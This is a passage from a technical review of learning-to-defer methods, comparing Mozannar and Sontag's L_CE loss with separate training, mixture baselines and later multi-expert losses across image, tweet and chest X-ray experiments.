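The advantage of L_CE was much larger when data were scarce. With the k = 5 expert and 2,000 training images, the system trained with L_CE at α = 1 was right on 70.12% of the test images, compared with 62.33% for the system trained separately. (The paper prints the difference as 7.89 points, but it is 7.79.) The two systems also divided the images between the classifier and the expert very differently.

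| Training images | Coverage, L_CE | Coverage, separate | Accuracy on kept images, L_CE | Accuracy on kept images, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25.7% | 69.3% | 62.8% | 50.3% |
| 2,000 | 35.9% | 72.9% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| 3,000 | 40.4% | 72.0% | 72.6% | 66.3% |
| 8,000 | 46.4% | 73.1% | 80.1% | 80.3% |
| 10,000 | 46.5% | 65.9% | 82.1% | 78.7% |
| 50,000 | 71.4% | 72.1% | 95.4% | 92.5% |

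The accuracies on kept images are not directly comparable, because a system that keeps only a quarter of the images can keep the easiest ones. The system accuracies are more informative. At 2,000 images, they imply that the expert was right on about 69% of the images deferred under L_CE and about 71% of those deferred under separate training. The expert's accuracy was therefore similar, but L_CE deferred 64% of all images and separate training only 27%. Under separate training, the classifier misclassified 41% of the images it kept.

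A likely cause is overconfidence. A network that has memorized 2,000 images tends to put nearly all its probability on one class for new images too, and separate training compares this inflated confidence with the output of another network. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the scores by one constant, chosen on held-out data so that confidence matches accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag describe using it for their X-ray baselines but not for CIFAR-10, so some of the 7.79 points may come from a correctable fault in the baseline.

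They explain L_CE's lead by noting that separate training has to fit two networks and L_CE only one. This is hard to reconcile with their remark, mentioned earlier, that computing the deferral score in a separate network gave identical results. They don't say how many training images that check used, so a shared network might still help when data are scarce. But the check suggests that the single softmax, which ranks all the options together, matters more than shared weights. At 50,000 images the coverages are almost equal and L_CE's lead is down to 0.88 points. The experiment is evidence about the effect of sample size, whether or not either method has a consistency proof.

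### Why the mixture baseline never deferred

The mixture of experts scored 90.40% for every k from 1 to 7, almost exactly the accuracy of the network alone, because it almost never deferred. Mozannar and Sontag list this result under the heading of consistency, but the inconsistency of L_mix would cause the opposite mistake, because at the population optimum of L_mix the only possible error is deferring too much.

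The baseline used a penalty of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for a wrong expert answer, whereas that analysis used 1. An expert who guesses at random among ten classes therefore has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 2.30 = 2.07.

The more important difference is that the network memorized its training data. The population analysis assumes that the classifier's loss cannot fall below the entropy of the label, which is never less than the classifier's error rate. On memorized images, the loss falls towards zero regardless of the error rate on new images. That error rate was almost 10% here, but the gate was trained using only the training loss.

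Suppose the classifier gives the true class of each training image a probability of 0.999, for a loss of 0.001. Deferring then lowers the loss by 0.001 on a class the expert knows and raises it by about 2.07 on any other class. The gate would have to be about 2,000 times as likely to be right as wrong about the expert's knowledge before deferral reduced the expected training loss. Lowering the loss for an expert error from 2.30 to 1, as in L_mix itself, would not reverse this comparison.

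The timing supports this explanation. At k = 8 and k = 9, the system deferred midway through training, while the classifier was still making mistakes on the training images. Around the 100th of 200 passes through the data, it classified 46% of the images itself at k = 8 and 40% at k = 9, and reached the 94.48% and 95.09% in the table. By the end of training, it had stopped deferring at these values too. At k = 10 it deferred because the expert was never wrong, so any remaining classifier loss favoured deferral.

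L_CE avoids this problem even though its network fits the training data just as well. Its deferral term, −log q_⊥, keeps its full weight on every image the expert gets right, however small the classifier's loss becomes. This follows from the form of the loss and isn't directly related to consistency. Mozannar and Sontag suggest that the mixture might work if the classifier and the gate learned from different data, because the gate would then train on realistic classifier errors.

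Mozannar and Sontag reimplemented the baseline themselves and made up the penalties for using the expert. They found that the 2018 paper's description of one parameter did not match its released code. The result points to a risk in training a gate on memorized data, but it doesn't test the original system.

### A harder task with a hundred classes

On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the network alone was 79.28% accurate, this time with data augmentation. The expert was right 94% of the time on the first k classes and guessed on the others. Mozannar and Sontag tested ten values of k, from 10 to 100, with α = 1.

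| k | System, L_CE | System, separate | Coverage, L_CE | Coverage, separate | Expert on deferred images, L_CE | Expert on deferred images, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78.67% | 78.48% | 89.2% | 99.2% | 47.4% | 18.1% |
| 30 | 81.02% | 79.67% | 84.8% | 94.0% | 68.9% | 51.5% |
| 50 | 83.80% | 81.92% | 74.5% | 86.7% | 76.1% | 64.4% |
| 70 | 87.58% | 85.15% | 62.2% | 79.6% | 83.4% | 71.1% |
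| 100 | 94.59% | 94.74% | 49.1% | 63.3% | 94.6% | 94.3% |

This is better evidence for L_CE than the CIFAR-10 table. For k between 30 and 90, the unweighted, consistent loss leads by about 1.65 points on average. At k = 50, L_CE deferred nearly twice as many images as separate training, and the expert was right on a larger share of them, so L_CE did more than increase deferral. If the only fault of separate training were overconfidence in its classifier, it would have deferred fewer images, but the expert should have done at least as well on them.

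The advantage disappears at both ends of the range. With k = 10, neither system was as accurate as the network alone. With k = 100, the expert is equally good on every class, so there is no pattern of strengths to learn, and separate training was ahead by 0.15 points.

### Human labels for only some of the images

In the experiments so far, the expert had labelled every training image. Mozannar and Sontag studied a more realistic case using CIFAR-10H, which contains about fifty crowdworkers' labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Drawing one label at random for each image gives an "average" human who is right 95.22% of the time, with 91.0% accuracy on cats and 97.8% on horses.

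Half of the 10,000 images were used for testing. The other 5,000 were the only images available for training with both a true label and a human label, because the 50,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 training images had no human labels. Mozannar and Sontag trained a model on the 5,000 images to predict human errors, used its predictions to fill in the missing data for the 50,000, and trained with L_CE on all of them. As an alternative, they trained on the 50,000 first and then fine-tuned on the 5,000.

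| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier on kept images | Human on deferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_CE, filled-in entries | 96.29 ± 0.25% | 51.67% | 99.2% | 93.18% |
| L_CE, two steps | 96.03 ± 0.21% | 60.81% | 98.11% | 92.77% |
| Separate training | 95.09 ± 0.40% | 79.48% | 96.09% | 90.94% |

Separate training did no better than the human alone, while L_CE with filled-in entries beat the human by about a point. The human made almost 90% of the L_CE system's errors. Both methods used a model of human errors trained on the same 5,000 images, so L_CE's 1.2-point gain over separate training did not come from needing fewer human labels.

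It also does not test consistency, because the filled-in entries are yes-or-no predictions. If the model predicts "right" whenever that is more likely than not, it will mark the human as right on nearly every cat, although the true rate is 91%. Training then treats the human as almost infallible on cats, and the system may defer an image even when the classifier is 95% sure and the human is only 91% likely to be right. This may be one reason for the low coverage. Weighting −log q_⊥ by the predicted probability would remove the distortion, since the expected loss depends on the human's correctness only through a(x).

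### Tweets

The tweet experiment produced a near-tie. The task was to classify 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The simulated expert's accuracy depended on whether a language model classified the tweet as African-American English. Mozannar and Sontag added a reference system that was given the tweet's group and the expert's accuracy on each group. It applied the best deferral rule to an ordinary classifier.

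| Expert | Expert alone | L_CE | Separate training | Known expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good on both groups | 89.76% | 93.36 ± 0.16% | 93.22 ± 0.11% | 93.57 ± 0.11% |
| Worse on African-American English | 84.28% | 92.91 ± 0.17% | 92.42 ± 0.40% | 93.22 ± 0.11% |
| Worse on other tweets | 80.40% | 90.42 ± 0.38% | 90.60 ± 0.13% | 91.09 ± 0.12% |

The text network alone classified 88.26% of the tweets correctly, and every combination of network and expert improved on that considerably. But the reference system was at most 0.7 points better than L_CE, so a better deferral method could have gained little. Joint training adds little when a standard classifier is adequate and the expert's strengths follow a simple pattern.

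The systems differed more in fairness. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. With the equally good expert, this gap was 0.03 for the expert alone, 0.23 for the classifier alone, 0.45 for separate training and 0.29 for L_CE. A combined system can have a larger gap than either part if deferral corrects mistakes for only one group. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 50% of harmless tweets in one group and 27% in the other. If it defers only the doubtful cases, and these are mostly in the second group, the expert may reduce the 27% to 5% and leave the 50% unchanged. The system then makes fewer mistakes overall, but the gap rises from 0.23 to 0.45.

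L_CE did not reliably prevent this. With the expert who was worse on other tweets, its gap was 0.23, compared with 0.15 for separate training.

### Chest X-rays at a chosen coverage

The largest test used CheXpert, a collection of over 224,000 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. Software had labelled the images from radiologists' written reports. Mozannar and Sontag trained systems to detect five conditions, including an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), with a separate deferral decision for each. The radiologist was again simulated, and was right with probability p if the image contained a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, and with probability q if it did not. Mozannar and Sontag reasoned that a patient with a device may have a medical history that the radiologist knows.

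A hospital may have limited radiologist time, so the comparison covered every level of coverage from 0 to 100%. For L_CE, Mozannar and Sontag ranked the test patients by g_⊥ − max g_k, the deferral score minus the highest class score, and applied the threshold τ described earlier. They set τ using the test patients, which makes the coverage exact. A hospital would have to set τ using earlier patients, so its coverage would drift somewhat from the target.

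This ranking is convenient but not quite the best one. As with the consultation fee, the lead reflects the ratio of the two accuracies, but the hospital would make the fewest errors at a given coverage by ranking patients on the difference, a − max η. For example, one patient might have a = 0.70 and max η = 0.50, and another a = 0.95 and max η = 0.70. The ratios are 1.40 and 1.36, so the threshold on scores defers the first patient first. But deferring the first patient raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.20, and deferring the second raises it by 0.25. Separate training ranks by the difference in confidence, so it has the better rule here if its probabilities are accurate.

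L_CE^α nevertheless did better than separate training in the experiment. Performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. For an expert with q = 0.7 and p = 1, the best AUC at any coverage was 0.019 to 0.042 higher than with separate training, depending on the condition. For an expert who was right 70% of the time on all images, the lead was only 0.003 to 0.010.

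That pattern suggests that the method finds where the expert is strong. The AUC averaged over all coverages supports this less clearly. For cardiomegaly, the average lead was 0.024 with the uniform expert and 0.027 with the uneven one. A uniform expert has no particular strengths to find, so most of the lead with the uneven expert must come from something else.

Tuning is one possible explanation for the difference in results. The baselines trained for four epochs (passes through the data) with ordinary cross-entropy. The proposed system trained for three epochs in the same way and one with L_CE^α, with α chosen separately for each condition to maximize the system's AUC on validation patients. Separate training used temperature scaling but had no setting tuned directly for the combined AUC. The results therefore support a loss with a tuned α, which is generally inconsistent. Mozannar and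 Sontag recommend tuning τ as well as α on validation data. To save time, one can train once at α = 1 on most of the data and then fine-tune on the remainder for each candidate α.

The choice of AUC as the metric also affects the comparison. Most patients don't have a given condition, so a simple baseline that defers only when its classifier is unsure keeps nearly all the patients it calls healthy. A few confidently missed cases among them then lower its AUC sharply. On cardiomegaly, when coverage was below 50%, the classifier trained with L_CE^α had an AUC on the kept patients at least 0.2 higher than this baseline's. But Mozannar and Sontag note that the baseline had the best accuracy on kept patients. The deferral loss measures accuracy, but they do not report the systems' overall accuracy on these X-rays.

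The lead over the baselines persisted with a smaller training set, and also when the left side of every X-ray was hidden in training and testing, so that even unlimited data could not have produced a perfect classifier. When a random rectangle was blanked out in the test images only, the lead in AUC shrank as the rectangle grew, but the lead in the area under the precision-recall curve stayed about the same.

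### Later comparisons

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, reran L_CE on CIFAR-10 with a 28-layer WideResNet. They kept α at 1, the only value for which L_CE has been proven consistent. Their expert was right 70% of the time on the first k classes and guessed on the rest. Across six training runs for each k from 2 to 8, their own one-versus-all loss had a small but steady lead over L_CE in accuracy. Both losses are consistent, so consistency does not explain this difference either.

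Verma and Nalisnick also checked whether L_CE estimates the expert's accuracy correctly. In theory, q_⊥ / (1 − q_⊥) recovers a(x), and q_⊥ never exceeds one half. With an expert who was right on 75% of the images in five classes and 20% in the others, the trained network assigned a q_⊥ above one half to 39.4% of the test images, for which the formula gives an estimated accuracy greater than 1. After they capped these values at 1, the estimates were still off by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 3.0 for the one-versus-all loss. A hospital that wants to add a consultation fee after training, or to rank patients by a − max η, would need to correct the estimates first.

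The broadest retest of the loss is the 2023 benchmark by Mozannar and colleagues, including both researchers behind the 2020 paper. The team tuned α over 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and added a baseline that defers when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold chosen on validation data. The table gives system accuracy for a selection of tasks. Real people provided the expert labels in every row but the first.

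| Task | L_CE^α | Separate training | Confidence threshold | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simulated expert, k = 5 | 78.5% | 62.1% | 74.7% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Tweets | 91.3% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 90.7% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 66.8% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 66.3% |
| Photographs with heavy noise (ImageNet-16H) | 70.7% | 74.3% | 75.6% | 60.4% |
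| X-rays: collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 96.3% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| X-rays: airspace opacity | 90.8% | 90.5% | 89.9% | 89.4% |

On the simulated task, which used a small three-layer network, L_CE^α beat separate training by 16 points. Part of that gap again seems to come from a problem with comparing confidence, since separate training also lost by more than 12 points to the simple threshold, which ignores where the expert is good. The mixture's 55.0% matches what the expert would score alone, so that system probably deferred nearly every image. The same kind of baseline did the opposite in 2020, when a larger network had memorized the data.

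The ranking changed on tasks with real people's labels. Of the nine in the benchmark's full table, separate training beat L_CE^α on six, lost on two and tied on one. Most of the differences were under a point, but separate training was ahead on CIFAR-10H, where L_CE had won in 2020. Mozannar and colleagues started from an already trained network for this task, which may have removed most of the difficulty that scarce data had caused separate training. They advise trying separate training first, and using a joint loss when the classifier needs to adapt to the expert.

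The benchmark's X-rays came with readings by real radiologists, unlike those in the 2020 test. Mozannar and colleagues examined four conditions. On the two the table leaves out, no method produced a team more accurate than the radiologist alone.

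## Several experts in one softmax

A hospital usually has several radiologists, so its system has to decide whom to ask as well as whether to ask. With J experts, each training example contains an image x, its true label and the experts' labels m_1, …, m_J. The rejector outputs 0 if the classifier should answer and j if expert j should. Let a_j(x) be the probability that expert j is right given x. As with one expert, the best rule picks the option most likely to be right, which has the largest value among η_1, …, η_K and a_1, …, a_J.

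### The loss and its minimizer

The 2020 reduction needs no new idea to cover this case. Each expert becomes one more option, ⊥_j, which makes K + J options in all. The weights follow as before: 1 for the true class and for every correct expert, and 0 for everything else. The loss is

L = −log q_y − Σ_j 𝟙{m_j = y} · log q_⊥j,

where q is one softmax over all K + J scores. If two of five radiologists diagnose a pneumonia patient correctly, that patient contributes three log terms. Verma and colleagues introduced this loss and proved that it is convex and consistent.

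Averaged over patients with the same image, the weight on class k is η_k and the weight on expert j is a_j. These weights add up to 1 + Σ_j a_j, so the optimal shares are

q*_k = η_k / (1 + Σ_j a_j) and q*_⊥j = a_j / (1 + Σ_j a_j).

The denominator is the same for every option, so the best option still has the largest share. Only the individual accuracies appear in the formula, so the optimum doesn't depend on whether two radiologists tend to make the same mistakes. It shouldn't, because the system will consult only one of them.

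### Copies of the same expert

If two diagnoses have probabilities η = (0.6, 0.4) and the only expert is right half the time, the system should answer with the first diagnosis. Adding four exact copies of the expert brings no new information and leaves the right decision the same, but it changes the optimal softmax shares.

| | First diagnosis | Second diagnosis | Each expert | All experts together | Lead of first diagnosis over an expert |
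|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.067 |
| Five copies | 0.171 | 0.114 | 0.143 | 0.714 | 0.029 |

With five copies, the experts hold 71% of the total between them, although the system should not defer to any of them.

The smaller lead matters less than it appears to, because the difference between the optimal scores is log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 in both rows. With or without the copies, a wrong choice between the first diagnosis and an expert raises the expected loss by at least 0.0046. However, the copies raise the minimum of the overall loss from 1.63 to 6.79, so most of what the network now minimizes concerns the experts.

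The copies also change how each patient affects training. As with one expert, the slope for score g_i is N · q_i − v_i, where q_i is the option's share, v_i is its weight and N is the sum of the weights. N is now one plus the number of experts who are right, and exact copies are all right or all wrong together. The table gives the slopes for an untrained network, whose shares are all equal.

| | N | True class | Wrong class | Each expert |
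|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, wrong | 1 | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One expert, right | 2 | −0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Five copies, wrong | 1 | −0.86 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Five copies, right | 6 | −0.14 | 0.86 | −0.14 |

Training pushes the wrong class down twice as hard when the expert is right as when the expert is wrong, and six times as hard with five copies of the expert. The curvature of the loss grows by the same factor.

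However, the whole gradient does not necessarily get longer. For the five copies, its length is 0.93 in both rows because the smaller pulls on the correct options offset the larger push on the wrong one. Montreuil and colleagues measured these quantities in trained linear models. The average gradient length was 0.59 with one expert and 0.61 with 32. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives rose only from 0.82 to 1.12, although the theoretical limit with 32 correct experts is 16.5. When the shares are spread over many options, each is small, which cancels most of the growth with N.

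### The objection to a single softmax

Montreuil and colleagues trace these effects to a mismatch between the softmax and the quantities it has to represent. The class probabilities must sum to one because each patient has exactly one true label, but the experts' accuracies need not. If five radiologists are each right 90% of the time, their accuracies sum to 4.5, and if all five are poor, the sum is much lower. A single softmax makes all the classes and experts compete for a fixed total. This preserves the order of the options, but the size of each share depends on how many other good experts the hospital employs. Montreuil and colleagues prove that the same competition occurs with the other comp-sum losses, not just the logarithmic one. The shared total also explains why an accuracy read off a trained network as q_⊥/(1 − q_⊥) can exceed one.

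One attempted fix, a 2026 loss by Liu and colleagues called PiCCE, keeps the single softmax but gives a log term only to the correct expert with the highest current score, so N is at most 2. The loss then treats every other correct expert as a wrong answer. Suppose a general radiologist and a chest specialist are both right, with shares of 0.30 and 0.20. The slopes on their scores are 2 × 0.30 − 1 = −0.40 and 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, so training raises the general radiologist's score and lowers the specialist's.

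Montreuil and colleagues tested this with two simulated experts and a linear model. In 15% of cases, the specialist was right 75% of the time, compared with 60% for both the generalist and the best classifier. The generalist was right in 73% of the cases that the specialist got right. Across five runs, the system trained with PiCCE never chose the specialist for that 15% of cases. The system trained with the full loss, which has a term for every correct expert, always did, but it deferred 87% of all cases when it should have deferred only the 15%. Montreuil and colleagues call the growth in N a plausible cause, though with two experts N is at most 3.

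### A separate output for each expert

Their own proposal, the decoupled loss, uses a softmax only for the classes. Let p be the softmax of the K class scores. Each expert has a score s_j, which a sigmoid turns into an estimated accuracy u_j = 1/(1 + e^(−s_j)). With t_j equal to 1 if expert j is right and 0 if not, the loss is

−log p_y − (λ/J) · Σ_j [t_j log u_j + (1 − t_j) log(1 − u_j)].

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is the average loss of J yes-or-no predictors, one per expert, multiplied by a positive constant λ. At the optimum, p_k = η_k and u_j = a_j, and the system answers if the largest p is at least the largest u. In the example with copies, the first diagnosis leads by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 however many copies there are. The slope of the loss with respect to an expert's score is (λ/J)(u_j − t_j), so training raises the score whenever that expert is right, whether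 or not the other experts are right.

The constant λ can take any positive value without changing the optimum. In a single softmax, however, halving the experts' terms would halve their weights, and the system would defer only when a_j / 2 exceeded every η. The same problem made L_CE^α inconsistent.

The one-versus-all loss, which Verma and colleagues extended to several experts, already gave each expert a separate sigmoid. It differs in also using sigmoids for the classes, so the class estimates need not sum to one during training. Montreuil and colleagues give an example with class estimates of 0.77, 0.73 and 0.69 and an expert estimate of 0.70. The system answers because 0.77 is the largest. A softmax of the same three class scores gives 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, so the expert's 0.70 is the largest and the system defers.

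With one expert and no shared layers, the decoupled loss is the same as the separate training that Mozannar and Sontag used as a baseline. The mixed results of the earlier comparisons therefore apply to it, and its classifier cannot adapt to the expert. Montreuil and colleagues usually share the network's earlier layers between the two tasks, so the experts' answers can still influence the classifier's features.

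### The excess-risk bound

The decoupled loss has a short consistency proof. At one image, the surrogate excess is

δ = KL(η‖p) + (λ/J) · Σ_j KL(a_j‖u_j),

where KL(a_j‖u_j) compares two coins that land heads with probabilities a_j and u_j. By Pinsker's inequality, no class probability is off by more than √(δ/2), and no expert's accuracy by more than √(Jδ/(2λ)). If the system picks the wrong option, it has underrated the best option, overrated the chosen one, or both, so the excess error is at most the sum of two such estimation errors. This gives

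excess error ≤ max{√2, √(2J/λ)} · √(surrogate excess).

If λ grows in proportion to the number of experts J, the factor stays constant, and it equals √2 at λ = J. If λ stays fixed, the factor grows as √J. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with 32 experts, Montreuil and colleagues set λ to ½, which makes the factor 11.3.

The factor quoted for the single softmax, √(2(J + 1)), also grows with the number of experts, but only because of how the bound was derived. The earlier calculation for two competing options holds no matter how many other options there are, so the excess error is at most 2√(surrogate excess) for any J. Separate outputs therefore reduce the factor from 2 to √2 at best, and even that comparison is loose because the two losses have different scales. The stronger case for the decoupled loss has to come from experiments.

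### How the two losses compare in practice

The largest gap appeared in a simulation with 24 overlapping experts, 16 classes, 900 training cases and linear models. The decoupled loss had an excess error of 0.0002, while the single softmax loss had 0.348. But the one-versus-all loss, which doesn't grow with N, also had a high excess error, 0.294. The number of correct experts therefore can't be the only reason for the failures.

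On CIFAR-10, Montreuil and colleagues trained a ResNet-12, a small image network, with simulated experts who were right 70%, 69%, 68% of the time and so on. Whenever a weaker expert was right, so were all the stronger ones, so extra experts were useless. The next table gives system accuracy on this task, CIFAR-10H and Covertype. For CIFAR-10H, the experts were human responses and only the final layer was trainable. For Covertype, the system identified forest type from map data, and the experts were five pretrained models.

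| Task | Experts | Single softmax | Decoupled | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simulated experts | 8 | 81.5% | 91.8% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, simulated experts | 32 | 71.2% | 91.9% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10H | 20 | 95.4% | 96.0% | 88.9% |
| Covertype | 5 | 89.9% | 93.4% | 92.9% |

In the CIFAR-10 simulation, the single softmax failed mainly by deferring too much. With 32 experts, it kept only 31% of the images and sent the rest to experts who were right at most 70% of the time, although its own classifier was right on 87% of all images. The experts' terms made up about 17.4 of the average total weight of 18.4. The decoupled loss kept 96% of the images.

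But the comparison was not quite even, because Montreuil and colleagues tuned λ for the decoupled loss on validation data and did no comparable tuning for the single softmax. Mozannar and Sontag had recommended tuning the deferral threshold τ. Setting τ high enough to prevent all deferral would alone have raised the single softmax's accuracy with 32 experts from 71% to 87%.

The result on human data was also less extreme in a larger repeat of the experiment. In the first CIFAR-10H runs, with 20 responses per image, the accuracy of the single softmax's classifier varied widely and fell to 74% on average. In the repeat, which had 45 runs with 5, 10 or 20 responses per image, it stayed between 88.5% and 89.3%. The decoupled loss still led in system accuracy by 0.6 to 0.7 points.

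### Thirty-six matched comparisons

The most careful experiment used Fashion-MNIST. Eight simulated specialists were each right 90% of the time on two to four kinds of clothing and 10% of the time on the rest. Montreuil and colleagues then made panels of 16 and 32 from exact copies of these eight. They trained with both losses for every combination of the three panel sizes, three network designs and four random seeds, which gave 36 pairs of runs that differed only in the loss.

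| Network | Loss | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared layers, two output layers | Decoupled | 95.93% | 95.85% | 95.85% |
| | Single softmax | 93.33% | 92.75% | 92.89% |
| Shared layers, one output layer | Decoupled | 95.89% | 95.77% | 95.93% |
| | Single softmax | 93.51% | 92.76% | 92.49% |
| Separate networks | Decoupled | 95.60% | 95.52% | 95.44% |
| | Single softmax | 93.42% | 93.02% | 93.06% |

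The decoupled loss performed better in all 36 comparisons. The use of separate networks rules out the possibility that it merely makes better use of shared layers. Montreuil and colleagues point out that the 36 results are not independent, because the runs share images and experts. The results are strong evidence about this task and panel, but weaker evidence about others.

The single softmax lost only 0.4 to 1.0 points when the panel was copied to grow from 8 to 32 experts, but the gap was already 2.2 to 2.6 points with the original eight, so duplication explains only a minor part of it. A likelier cause is that the original specialists overlap and the experts' terms already dominate. At the start of training, the gradient from those terms on the shared layers was about three times as large as the gradient from the class term, and the two largely opposed each other (cosine about −0.7). With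 the decoupled loss, the experts' gradient was less than half as large as the classifier's and nearly at right angles to it. The choice of λ hardly mattered, since mean accuracy stayed between 95.7% and 96.1% for every value from 1/16 to 8.

The decoupled loss still did better than the single softmax when experts charged consultation fees. With a fee of 0.8/j per case for expert j, the average cost of errors and fees was 0.082 with the decoupled loss and 0.140 with the single softmax, compared with 0.084 for never deferring.

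The comparisons on real data all used more than one expert, so they provide little evidence about the original 2020 loss. In the measurements on linear models with one expert (J = 1), the single softmax had about twice the curvature of the decoupled loss but a shorter average gradient.

An older experiment, however, suggests that duplicating an expert does not always hurt the single softmax's decisions, even when its probabilities are poor. Verma and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 4 to 20 copies of an expert who was right 70% of the time on five classes and guessed on the others. The one-versus-all loss was more accurate with up to 12 copies, but the single softmax was the most accurate with 20. The softmax's estimates of the experts' accuracy were worse throughout, with an average error of about 4.5 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the one-versus-all loss.

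### Why researchers keep using the single softmax

The single softmax is easy to add to an existing classifier. It needs J more outputs and one log term per correct expert, with no λ to choose. The consistency proof covers any number of experts. Dang and colleagues describe the 2020 formulation as the standard for methods that train the classifier and the rejector together, and they extend it to hospitals where different experts are on duty at different times. For each case, their softmax covers the classes and only the available experts. At the optimum, removing an absent expert doesn't change the order of the remaining options, so the system can skip that expert's score. Because the feedback shows only whether the chosen option was right, the system occasionally picks an option at random to collect data on the others.

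The loss is also a sum with one term per expert, which helps when expert answers are expensive. Standard training needs every expert's answer on every example, and if the experts are large language models, that can cost more than deferral later saves. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) instead pick one expert at random for each example and pay for its answer with a probability that is high when the rejectors that still fit the data disagree about that expert. An answer with a one-in-ten chance of being bought counts ten times, which keeps the estimated loss correct on average. In their experiments, this matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries.

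The main version of this method trains the classifier first and then treats it as one of the experts. The softmax covers only the experts, so the system routes each input to one of several models. A second version trains everything together over all K + J options. The decoupled loss is also a sum over experts, so the same sampling trick should work for it.

Other researchers keep the shared scores but change the loss. The multi-expert losses in the 2020 family are not realizable-consistent, so Mao and colleagues proposed a family that is, under mild conditions. If n experts are right on an example, their loss is

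(1 − n) · Ψ(q_y) + Σ_j 𝟙{m_j = y} · Ψ(q_y + q_⊥j),

where Ψ is a decreasing function. With one expert it reduces to their earlier loss based on the combined share of the true class and deferral. With several, the logarithm no longer works. If two experts are right, the first term becomes −Ψ(q_y) = log q_y, and training can lower the loss without limit by shrinking the share of the correct diagnosis.

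The choice Ψ(t) = 1 − t avoids this, and Mao and colleagues prove that it is also Bayes-consistent. The loss becomes one minus the combined share of all the correct options, which is again the expected cost of choosing an option at random. It also has the same flat region. When Montreuil and colleagues trained with it on CIFAR-10, the system deferred every image to experts who were right about 70% of the time, and its own classifier did no better than guessing.
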